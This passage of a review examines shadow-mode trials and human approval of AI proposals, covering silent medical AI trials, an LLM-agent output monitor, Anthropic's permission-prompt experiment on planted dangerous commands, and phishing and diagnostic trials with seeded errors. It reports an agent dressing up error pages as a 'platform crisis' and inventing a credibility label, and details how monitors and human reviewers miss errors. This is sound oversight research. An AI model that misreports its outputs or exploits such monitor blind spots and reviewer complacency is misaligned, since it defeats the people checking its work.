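The forecast of misses was too optimistic. In the silent run, every patient who died or went to intensive care had at some point reached the medium- or high-risk group. After launch, 1.6% of such patients had never left the low-risk group. That share is small, but it shows that a clean shadow record does not guarantee a miss rate of zero.

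Comparing shadow-mode results with live performance is complicated because a live alert can change the outcome it predicts. If a doctor acts on a correct alert and prevents the patient's decline, the alert looks like a false alarm in the data. Pou-Prom and colleagues warn that retraining on such data could make the model worse. Shadow mode gives the team cleaner data than any later stage because the AI has not yet affected the outcomes used to judge it.

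### From silent reading to assisted reading

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed one language-model system from stored data through a silent run to use by staff. The system reads clinical notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. For each side effect, it records whether the patient has it now or had it before, how severe it is, whether the clinician blamed the treatment, and how certain the clinician was.

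On 263 past notes, the system detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. From May to July 2025, the system silently processed 884 new notes, and F1 fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The live scores pool severity, cause and certainty. Pooling does not explain the drop, because all three had scored 0.92 or 0.93 for current side effects on the old notes.

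Gallifant and colleagues think the likely reasons are newer note templates, different writing habits and a wider range of cases, but they did not test these separately. Errors in the human labels could also have contributed. An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely, but the research assistant labelled the other 782 alone.

The researchers then tested the system as an aid. In a preparatory study, two research coordinators who used it for three months took an average of 161 seconds per note, compared with an estimated 600 seconds unaided. In the main test, a randomised crossover, 17 research staff each labelled some notes with the AI's suggestions and some without. The suggestions cut the median time from 428 to 242 seconds. Staff graded every current side effect correctly in 25.9% of notes with the AI and 19.4% without it. The 95% confidence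 interval for that improvement only just excludes no effect.

Agreement among the staff rose far more than accuracy did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on severity rose from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other. Gallifant and colleagues think people probably anchored on the AI's suggestions, which would raise agreement whether or not the suggestions were right. They say their study could not distinguish better consistency from complacency.

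The notes in the crossover also came from the old collection, on which the AI had done well. The experiment therefore does not show how staff would perform with suggestions as unreliable as those in the silent run. A team that moves from shadow mode to summary approval should test its reviewers on recent live items, including some the AI got wrong.

### Estimating misses when urgent cases are rare

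Reading chest X-rays is the closest medical parallel to working through a ticket queue. Most X-rays are normal, a few show cancer, and an AI can move suspicious ones to the front. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran such a system in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The system can detect 124 kinds of finding, and the hospitals had to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue.

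In June and July 2024, the system processed 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested. The log showed how many of these it would have prioritised, but two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer. The researchers therefore estimated the misses from a separate set of 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. They assumed that 1% of the live X-rays, or 138, showed a detectable cancer, and compared three settings:

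| Findings that give priority | Known cancers prioritised | Live X-rays prioritised | Estimated misses among 138 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 13 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 6 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 4 |

Clinicians chose the 32 findings. Using 41 would have caught about two more cancers but added over 2,000 X-rays to the priority queue. Shadow mode suits this kind of decision because a team can try many settings on the same log without changing anyone's care.

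The reported share of unprioritised X-rays without cancer, 99.95%, is less impressive than it sounds, because 99% of all the X-rays were free of cancer at the assumed rate. The estimated number of misses is more useful, though it may be too low. The set of known cancers included only those the original radiologist had reported as abnormal, so it could not test the AI on cancers that people had overlooked. It also consisted of old data, and tests on old data overstated how well the kidney model and the note-reading agent would do live.

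A support team could use the same two-part design. It could run the AI on several hundred old urgent tickets to estimate the AI's miss rate, and use the shadow run to count how many tickets the AI would flag each day. The few urgent tickets that arrive during the shadow run would give a rough check on the estimated miss rate.

### Twenty-six days without an alarm

A shadow log can also contain no alarms. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built a monitor for a language-model agent already in daily use. The monitor looks for errors that the agent has turned into plausible text. The agent had once received error pages and written them up as a "platform crisis". The monitor checks each output against five fixed rules, and if one fires, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word.

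Wu preregistered the conditions for leaving shadow mode before looking at the shadow data. The monitor could have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, it needed at least one confirmed catch or a clean record, and quiet days had to cost almost nothing. He did this because the people who decide whether a detector is ready are usually those who built it and want to use it.

The first run, on June 29, produced a false alarm. A rule against repetitive filler text fired on star ratings, which about ten sources used legitimately. It would have fired again every day, so Wu fixed the rule immediately. The registered shadow period began the next day, and the monitor raised no alarms for 26 days. Wu then switched it on, and it raised no alarms in 12 observed days of live use.

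By the 3/*n* rule, those 26 days suggest that the monitor would raise a false alarm on fewer than about 11% of days, as long as later days resemble them. They can't show how many failures it missed, because nobody knows how many real failures there were. The log would look the same whether there were no failures or the monitor had missed five. Wu reports the monitor's live precision as undefined because it raised no alarms.

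Other evidence suggests that the monitor does miss things. In offline tests it caught all six past failures that its rules were based on, but none of four examples of new kinds of failure. In August, after the monitor went live, a person reading the agent's output noticed that the agent had invented a credibility label and rated a social-media source too highly. None of the monitor's five rules could have detected either problem, so Wu added a sixth that could.

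Allowing promotion on a clean record is reasonable for this monitor because it only reads and reports, a person can switch it back to shadow mode with one setting, and people still read the agent's output. For ticket triage, a clean record would be too weak a condition, since an AI that never marked anything urgent would meet it.

A silent log can also mean that something is disconnected. Wu lists ten faults in the monitor itself. For five days it scanned only three disabled jobs while recording that all was well. For about two months, its automated tests wrote invented failures into the live history meant to serve as evidence. The setting that would take it out of shadow mode was not connected to the program, so turning it on would have changed nothing. Wu found that fault and the contaminated history while preparing to take the monitor out of shadow mode. On the first day after he did,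 its findings still had no effect on the scores they were meant to change.

A team can detect such faults by sending a seeded error through the whole system and checking that it appears in the log. Wu did something similar offline by disabling each rule and confirming that the monitor then missed the corresponding past failure. His study covers one system, which he built, ran and judged himself with help from an AI, so it is mainly useful as a detailed account of what can go wrong.

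### Few published runs for tickets, alerts or moderation

Hardly any organisations have published full results from a shadow run that routes tickets, security alerts or content for moderation. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) comes fairly close, but it concerns software requests sent to outside providers. It includes a few sample records from a new routing system running silently beside the old one. In one record, both systems chose the same provider. In two others, the old system kept using a provider that was having trouble, and the new one would have switched. The paper presents these records as illustrations of the method, not as a complete experiment.

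Security researchers have mostly published benchmarks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) has an agent investigate each alert by searching a working security-monitoring system that contains recordings of known attacks. This tests how well the agent investigates, but not how it would handle a particular company's future alerts or whether it would do better than that company's analysts.

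The same gap affects *SIR-Bench* (2026), in which an agent recognised 97.1% of real threats and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper gives typical ranges for analysts of 85–90% and 70–80% respectively. Those ranges come from general operational data, so the people and the agent did not judge the same alerts, whereas in a shadow run they would.

Fraud detection and content moderation have little public evidence of this kind either. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 49 sources, including 18 on fraud and related investigations. None of the 18 gave clean figures for time or cost per decision, or evidence that the model's confidence scores were well calibrated. The moderation papers were somewhat better on time and cost, but Gabani had searched more specifically for work on live moderation systems. Gabani points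 out that companies have a reason not to publish details of a working system, since these could help people evade it. Some of the tools are also very new. GitHub (2026) opened its agentic workflows to public preview only in June.

Medicine has far more published runs, but their quality varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Almost all reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what was true of the clinic's patients, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little about how staff would work with the tools.

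No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that some of the reviewed trials used measures with no clinical use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also concludes that the methods are not yet standardised. CANAIRI, an international project introduced in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), is now working on guidance.

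### What agreement with people can hide

Scoring an AI by how often it agrees with staff treats the staff's decisions as correct. Suppose support workers send 50 of 500 daily tickets to the wrong team. An AI that routed every ticket correctly would disagree with them on those 50 and score 90%, while one that copied their mistakes could score higher. Having someone read the disagreements solves part of this problem. That person should also read a random sample of the agreements to catch mistakes that the workers and the AI share.

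The result also depends on whose decisions the AI is compared with. In the study of clinical notes, the oncologist and the trained assistant agreed closely on severity, but research staff working without the AI often disagreed with one another. An AI could have looked much better or worse depending on which staff member's labels the team compared it with.

Some tickets have several acceptable routes, like the incidents in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* that needed more than one team. A checkout failure might reasonably start with payments engineering or with the team that released the morning's update. If the human picks one and the AI picks the other, a strict comparison counts the AI's choice as an error. A fairer comparison would show a reviewer both choices without saying which is the AI's, and let her accept both.

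The type of alert an agent handles worst can depend on which kind of error is counted. The agent in *SIR-Bench* recognised 99.3% of real brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries many passwords, but dismissed only 61.0% of false alarms about them. For misconfigured systems, it dismissed 82.7% of false alarms but recognised only 94.0% of real problems. A team worried about wasted work would therefore look first at the brute-force alerts, and one worried about missed threats at the misconfigurations.

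Even in a careful study, subgroup results can reveal problems that the summary misses. Kwong and colleagues say that their repaired model correctly cleared more than 50% of unobstructed kidneys in every subgroup, but the figure in their table for children with a swollen left kidney is 48%. The difference is small and did not involve missed obstructions.

Finally, no one reacts to an AI in shadow mode. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes stages for testing a medical AI, leaves automation bias, overrides and ease of use to later studies with clinicians. The CHARTwatch team could only learn how often staff followed the recommended care after launch. In the first months, staff took patients' vital signs as often as the plan required after about 65% of alerts. More than a year later, they did so after 74%. Operators may also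 reject proposals that match past decisions, and live tests in customer support can reveal this. And if an AI would have asked the shop owner a question, the shadow log cannot contain her answer.

### What a shadow run costs and how long it lasts

Running the model is often the cheapest part of a shadow run. The note-reading agent cost about 2.1 cents per note, or $18.50 for all 884. At that price, a 30-day run on 15,000 tickets would cost about $315. Part of the cost came from running some steps three times and using another model to settle differences. A single pass cost about half as much, but it reduced F1 on the old notes from 0.92 to 0.78. A team that plans to use the more expensive version live should also use it in the shadow run, so that it tests the system it will deploy.

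Trusted labels take more staff time. Labelling all 884 notes would take about 105 hours if each took the 428 seconds that unaided staff needed in the crossover experiment. A support team gets its first set of labels without extra work because people already triage every ticket, but checking 50 disagreements a day at a minute each would still add 25 hours over 30 days. Shadow runs also require paying engineers. During the CHARTwatch run, developers, hospital IT staff and clinicians from three specialties met every week.

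The published runs described here lasted from 26 days to about ten months. The X-ray run lasted two months, the note-reading run three months, and the first kidney trial about five months. The CHARTwatch team planned for four months and added six more when the pandemic changed the ward and moved its patients. Pou-Prom and colleagues say no framework exists for deciding how long a silent run should last. They suggest considering how common the outcome is, how accurate the model needs to be, how many systems supply its data, and what updates are due.

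Teams that plan a shadow run by the number of cases can easily overlook the last of these. CHARTwatch's developers found the troponin problem in shadow mode because the hospital happened to change the test during the run. A support team could keep its AI in shadow mode through a major product release or a change to the ticket form, even if it already had enough tickets.

Waiting also deprives people of any benefit the system would have brought. When the CHARTwatch team published its account, it was still evaluating whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes, so it could not yet say how much benefit patients had missed during the extra six months.

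## Controlled experiments on people who approve AI proposals

A shadow run cannot measure the reviewer's catch rate, *d*, because staff do not see the AI's proposals. Measuring *d* also requires knowing which proposals are wrong, so experimenters plant the errors.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest of these experiments comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The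 underlying command stayed the same, so approval did no damage.

Anthropic put the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the check alone caught 800 and people alone caught 6, and the other two figures follow by subtraction:

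| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People were a poor backup for the check. They stopped 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

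The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer started out perfect and never fell below 20%, which is still higher than the testers' starting rate. Tiredness may not explain the whole decline, because Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

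Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment. This makes the 89% hard to judge, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant prompting, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through.

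It is unclear how much of this applies to a ticket queue. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them more careless than a support worker whose customers will complain, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. A dangerous command is also visible in the prompt, whereas an approver has to read the ticket to see that "normal, billing" is wrong. This makes routing proposals harder to check, although the approver is reading plain English and knows the product.

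Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment gives a precise average over 1,053 people but doesn't show how much they differ. Perhaps one tester in seven was vigilant and would have stopped nearly every such command, or perhaps each tester would have stopped about one in seven. The difference matters to a company with two approvers, because it depends on how vigilant those two people are.

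Anthropic also sells the product that performed best. It published the result while making that product the default, and it tested the product on the kind of command the product is designed to block. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The 13.6% is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate for triage. With the earlier routing figures of half a minute per review and 20 minutes per error, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves more time than she spends only if the AI is wrong on more than 18% of tickets. If she catches 5%, the AI would have to be wrong on more than half of them.

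### Phishing emails and planted verdicts

A trial at Microsoft comes much closer to triage. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the company's agent for emails that users have reported as phishing. He recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each a queue of 25 real emails to classify as malicious or not. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict on each email and could open its written explanation. A third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved.

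The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. To create a false "not malicious" verdict, he paired a real phishing email with the agent's explanation of a similar harmless one. For example, a phishing email that posed as a Microsoft 365 message got the agent's explanation of a genuine one. He made sure that nothing in the explanation obviously contradicted the email. Each queue contained one false "not malicious" verdict and one false alarm.

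| Agent's verdict | Correct response | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Confirm | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, planted error | Overrule | 46% | 52% |
| Not malicious, correct | Confirm | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, planted error | Overrule | 54% | 83% |

The percentages are the share of analysts' answers that were correct. The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict. The differences on "malicious" verdicts are small enough to be chance, but the difference on false clearances is large. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these attacks, compared with 17% for the control group.

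A false clearance in security is like a missed urgent ticket, so this is the most worrying error here for a triage team. But the same verdicts also raised analysts' accuracy on harmless emails by 21 points. In a queue of 25 emails, that is about four more correct clearances, compared with 0.3 more missed attacks.

The "not malicious" verdict may have caused both changes mostly by making analysts readier to call any email harmless. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones. The usual measure of that ability, *d′*, was about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the analysts who saw the verdict. These are rough calculations from group averages, but they suggest that the verdict barely affected how well analysts could distinguish the emails.

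That was a fairly reasonable response, because Bono had told the participants that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, and he paid them for speed as well as accuracy. He tried to offset this by awarding four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email.

Bono concludes that people should review only the emails the agent calls malicious, which is how the product works, because they mostly agree with its clearances. That goes a little too far, since the analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses. The time reviews take is a better argument for his conclusion. The analysts seem to have spent about two minutes on each email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, which would hardly be long enough to open the files.) At that rate, reading the 490 unflagged tickets in the example queue would take over 16 hours, twice the working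 day lost to the one missed ticket. For some protection, a company could have people read a sample of the clearances without showing them the agent's verdict.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have run similar trials with general-purpose chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. Half could choose to consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could choose to consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

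Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three altered cases, it lowered them by about 28 points on each. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, so this kind of training does not fully protect people from flawed advice. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

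An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues does have an unaided comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives its figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers correctly rated 19.8% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, compared with 79.7% of the others. Very experienced readers did best on the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, but still rated only 45.5% of them correctly, compared with 82.3% of the others.

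Planted errors were far more common in both medical studies than urgent tickets are in the example queue. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions on nearly a third of the later mammograms and still followed many of them. A support worker who sees one wrong clearance in 490 has even less reason to be suspicious.

### Does a better AI make a worse reviewer?

If reviewers relax when the AI is usually right, a more accurate AI could in principle lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who makes the effort to check only if the AI's signal leaves enough doubt to justify it. A more precise AI leaves doubt less often, so the person checks less and lets through mistakes she would otherwise have corrected.

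He tested this on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 job applications for a software post. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so he knew which candidates were good enough. Recruiters worked either with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate to expect it to be. All recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback before judging the 32 that counted.

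Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. They also scored lower, but the difference was statistically significant only when each decision was weighted by the recruiter's stated confidence, not when the measure was simply whether to interview the candidate.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the paper's regression results as showing plain accuracy of 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. He also points out that the instructions differed in more than the number. Recruiters with the stronger AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the weaker AI read "well" and "some". He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

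Collins reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Dell'Acqua's. The stronger AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, and the recruiters lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy by overruling it when it was right, which suggests they intervened too often. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised medical trials that show a milder version of this pattern. Doctors working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

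Dell'Acqua's result is therefore weak support for deliberately using a worse AI. It is better evidence that reviewers can fail both by accepting wrong proposals and by declining correct ones. Declining correct proposals caused most of the harm in this experiment, and a team that measures only wrong acceptances would miss it.

### Pilots who had to consent

Cockpit researchers studied approval well before language models existed. Billings had insisted that a pilot's consent be informed, and Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots met that standard in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent instructions (clearances) that the automation would carry out if the pilot agreed. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene.

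*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is inappropriate or impossible, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects or carries out the instruction in an undesirable way. Pilots often missed both kinds, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

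Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots in automated cockpits tend to check the instruments that should change, to confirm that the system is doing what they asked. In some aircraft, entering a new runway also deletes the altitude limits already set for the descent. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't look for it.

People who approve triage decisions can make the same mistake. Suppose the AI proposes to mark the shop owner's ticket as a duplicate, which in this system also closes the ticket and stops updates to the customer. A reviewer who carefully compares the two tickets has checked only whether they match, and she may never consider whether the customer should stop hearing from the company.

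Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation each made pilots worse at detecting conflicts. Pilots also like being asked for consent, but that does not show that the arrangement works. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred to give consent, mainly because it kept them in control. This preference was weaker when they were busy.

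### What a summary does to the approver

An alert reviewer can still approve a mistake if the summary leaves out the fact that would reveal it. Suppose the AI mistakes the shop owner's report of checkout errors for a question about her own bill, and the approvals panel shows "Customer reports a payment problem; normal, billing; high confidence". The first part is true, but the summary omits that morning's software update and that her customers are the ones who cannot pay. Without those facts, the proposal looks sensible.

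The omission arises because the same misreading produced both the routing and the summary, so the two agree. Bono's planted explanations worked in much the same way, since each fitted the wrong verdict and did not obviously conflict with the email.

The reviewer can catch this error only by opening the ticket. Suppose all the AI's errors are like this, reading a summary takes half a minute, opening a ticket takes another minute, and she recognises nine errors in ten once she has the ticket in front of her. The AI is right 90% of the time and an error costs 20 minutes:

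| Arrangement | Review time per ticket | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | 0 min | 2.0 min | 2.0 min |
| Reads summaries, opens one ticket in ten | 0.6 min | 1.82 min | 2.42 min |
| Reads summaries, opens every ticket | 1.5 min | 0.2 min | 1.7 min |

Reading summaries and opening a few tickets takes the most time of the three options once missed errors are counted. The review itself takes 60% less time than opening every ticket, but the reviewer catches only 9% of errors instead of 90%. If the panel instead showed the customer's opening sentence beside the proposal, and she could recognise the error from it in the same half minute, the total would be 0.7 minutes. Ordinary software should copy the sentence from the ticket, because a model that misread the ticket might also choose an unhelpful sentence to quote.

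Longer explanations are a less certain remedy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 above the group that saw the single diagnosis.

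When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 30.6% of the time if it came alone. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. A regression that adjusted for this difference still showed an advantage for the reasoning, but there was no significant advantage among cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong.

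Radiologists did worst with the ranked list. Doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind, yet when the list's first choice was wrong, the radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Each format had only four to seven wrong cases, so these rates are imprecise, but the list did not make them more sceptical of its top option.

Citations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

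In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept her correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she judged that none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have concerned harder questions. *AI Consilium* describes two studies with consistent results. Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

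An explanation should help a reviewer catch errors when it lets her quickly compare the proposal with something the AI did not write. This is an inference, because none of these trials varied the effort of checking, but it fits their mixed results. A radiologist can read a chain of reasoning about a scan and still have no quick way to find the false step. With a ticket, the comparison is easy if the customer's own words are beside the proposal and stand out. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

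### Remedies for weak review

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy for this bias in a trial of 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

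The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The general accuracy figure is less likely to have helped, since Bono's analysts also had one and still missed 46% of false clearances. The case-by-case rating shows reviewers which cases to check closely, so the review is partly an automated check, and it will fail whenever the other models make the same mistake as the first. A support team could copy the idea by having a second model read the original ticket, without the first model's summary, and highlight the proposals on which the two disagree.

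Another common suggestion is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. The doctors in Chanda's study did this, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Every doctor answered first, so the study cannot show whether they would have given up more if they had seen the AI's answer first. It suggests that a team should store the reviewer's first answer and send disagreements to a second person, instead of inviting the first reviewer to change her mind.

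Analysts in Bono's control group had no verdict to follow, so their results give an idea of how fully independent review would perform. They caught 83% of the planted misses but also called 35% of harmless emails malicious. At that rate, a worker who independently read 50 unflagged tickets a day would raise about 17 false disagreements, which someone would have to settle.

Nearly all these experiments use seeded errors to measure reviewers, not to improve them. A team can do the same without knowing whether the errors also keep people alert. If it plants one wrong proposal in a reviewer's queue each working day, after 50 days it can estimate a catch rate of around 54% to within about 14 percentage points. Placing the errors at random times of day would also show whether the reviewer tires, which Anthropic's figures cannot show for any one person. The planted errors should include plausible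 ones, like Bono's, as well as obvious ones.

The last suggestion is to show the reviewer what an action will do instead of the command or label that does it. The pilots' trouble with automation that did more than they expected is a good argument for this, although none of these experiments compared the two displays. For the shop owner's ticket, "normal, billing" might become "leaves the urgent queue; billing next reads its tickets tomorrow at nine; the customer gets no reply before then". Ordinary software can work this out from the routing rules, so the description stays accurate even when the AI has misread the ticket.

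## Randomised tests in live customer support

A live test that randomly assigns real customers to one of two ways of handling them can show what happens to customers and workloads when a company stops asking for human approval. Experiments with planted errors measure what reviewers miss, but not these effects. The fullest published set of such live tests comes from T-Tech. Borovkov and colleagues describe how its support system moved from logging, to acting with approval, to acting automatically, and they tested the removal of the last human check separately.

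### From logged clicks to automatic action

T-Tech's operators work in a structured interface with a chat window, customer records and step-by-step procedures. In the logging stage, software records each action and what the operator could see at the time, such as the last 30 chat messages and the open procedure. The company then trains a small language model on these records to predict the operator's next action. On held-out logs, the model matched the operator's action 65.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model that Borovkov and colleagues tried without such training, matched it 32.9% of the time.

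In the approval stage, the model takes minor steps by itself, such as switching screens. It needs an operator's approval for "critical" actions, which affect the customer or the company, such as sending a message or closing the chat. If the operator rejects a proposal, she works by hand until the next critical action, when the model resumes. Her correction becomes training data. Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 logged actions raised the model's accuracy in matching the operator's choice from 14.9% to 25.7% on the kind of case operators had rejected, and barely changed it on ordinary cases.

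Operators' verdicts are also used to train the critic that scores proposed actions. The critic takes the session and the proposal as input and outputs "accept" or "reject". Its score is the probability it assigns to "accept". In an offline test, precision was 74.7% with the critic's score and 70.8% with the first model's own confidence. To meet its target of about 90% acceptance, T-Tech has to set a high score threshold and leave many proposals to people.

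The system goes through a calibration period before it may finish sessions alone. During this period, it executes the actions that pass the threshold, but an operator always checks the final action, which closes the session. The operator can refuse the closure and fix whatever the AI got wrong or left out. T-Tech adjusts the threshold according to how often operators refuse closures and correct earlier steps, then lets the system complete sessions from start to finish. A new process reaches this point within about two weeks.

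In the final check, the operator judges a whole session instead of one isolated step, but by then the customer may have already read a bad message. It is unclear how often the system sends messages without approval, because the paper is inconsistent. Its method lets the system execute any critical action that passes the threshold, including sending messages, but its ethics statement says that sending a message requires explicit human approval.

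### Three tests of operator time

Borovkov and colleagues report three tests that randomly assigned customers to groups. In "selective automation", the system handles cases above the threshold alone and passes the rest to an operator.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Length | Operator time per customer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, against selective automation | 15,500 | 7 days | 227 s to 139 s | 39% |
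| Scripted chatbot, against selective automation | 77,000 | 32 days | 125 s to 105 s | 16% |
| Mandatory final confirmation, against automatic completion | 17,000 | 7 days | 188 s to 150 s | 20% |

The third test is the most useful for a team deciding on promotion, because both groups had the same AI and differed only in whether a person had to confirm the end of each session. The paper reports a 25% reduction in time, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 28%, but its averages give 20%, which is outside that interval. Most likely, someone divided the 37.5-second reduction by the shorter time instead of the longer one, which gives exactly 25%. If so, the corrected interval is about 19% to 22%, and the reduction is still well established.

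At 37.5 seconds for each of 17,000 customers, the total is about 177 hours of work in a week. Under the rule for asking or acting, whether saving those hours is worthwhile depends on how many errors the final check was catching. T-Tech tracks how often operators refuse a closure, but Borovkov and colleagues do not publish the figure.

The savings from different tests can't be added together. Selective automation took 139, 105 and 150 seconds per customer in the three tests, so the mix of customers or issues must have differed between them.

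In automation mode, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. That share includes sessions in which the customer did not reply within a time limit, and T-Tech counted a new session if the customer wrote again later. If the AI sent the shop owner with the broken checkout an answer about invoices, and she gave up and telephoned instead, her session would count as automated.

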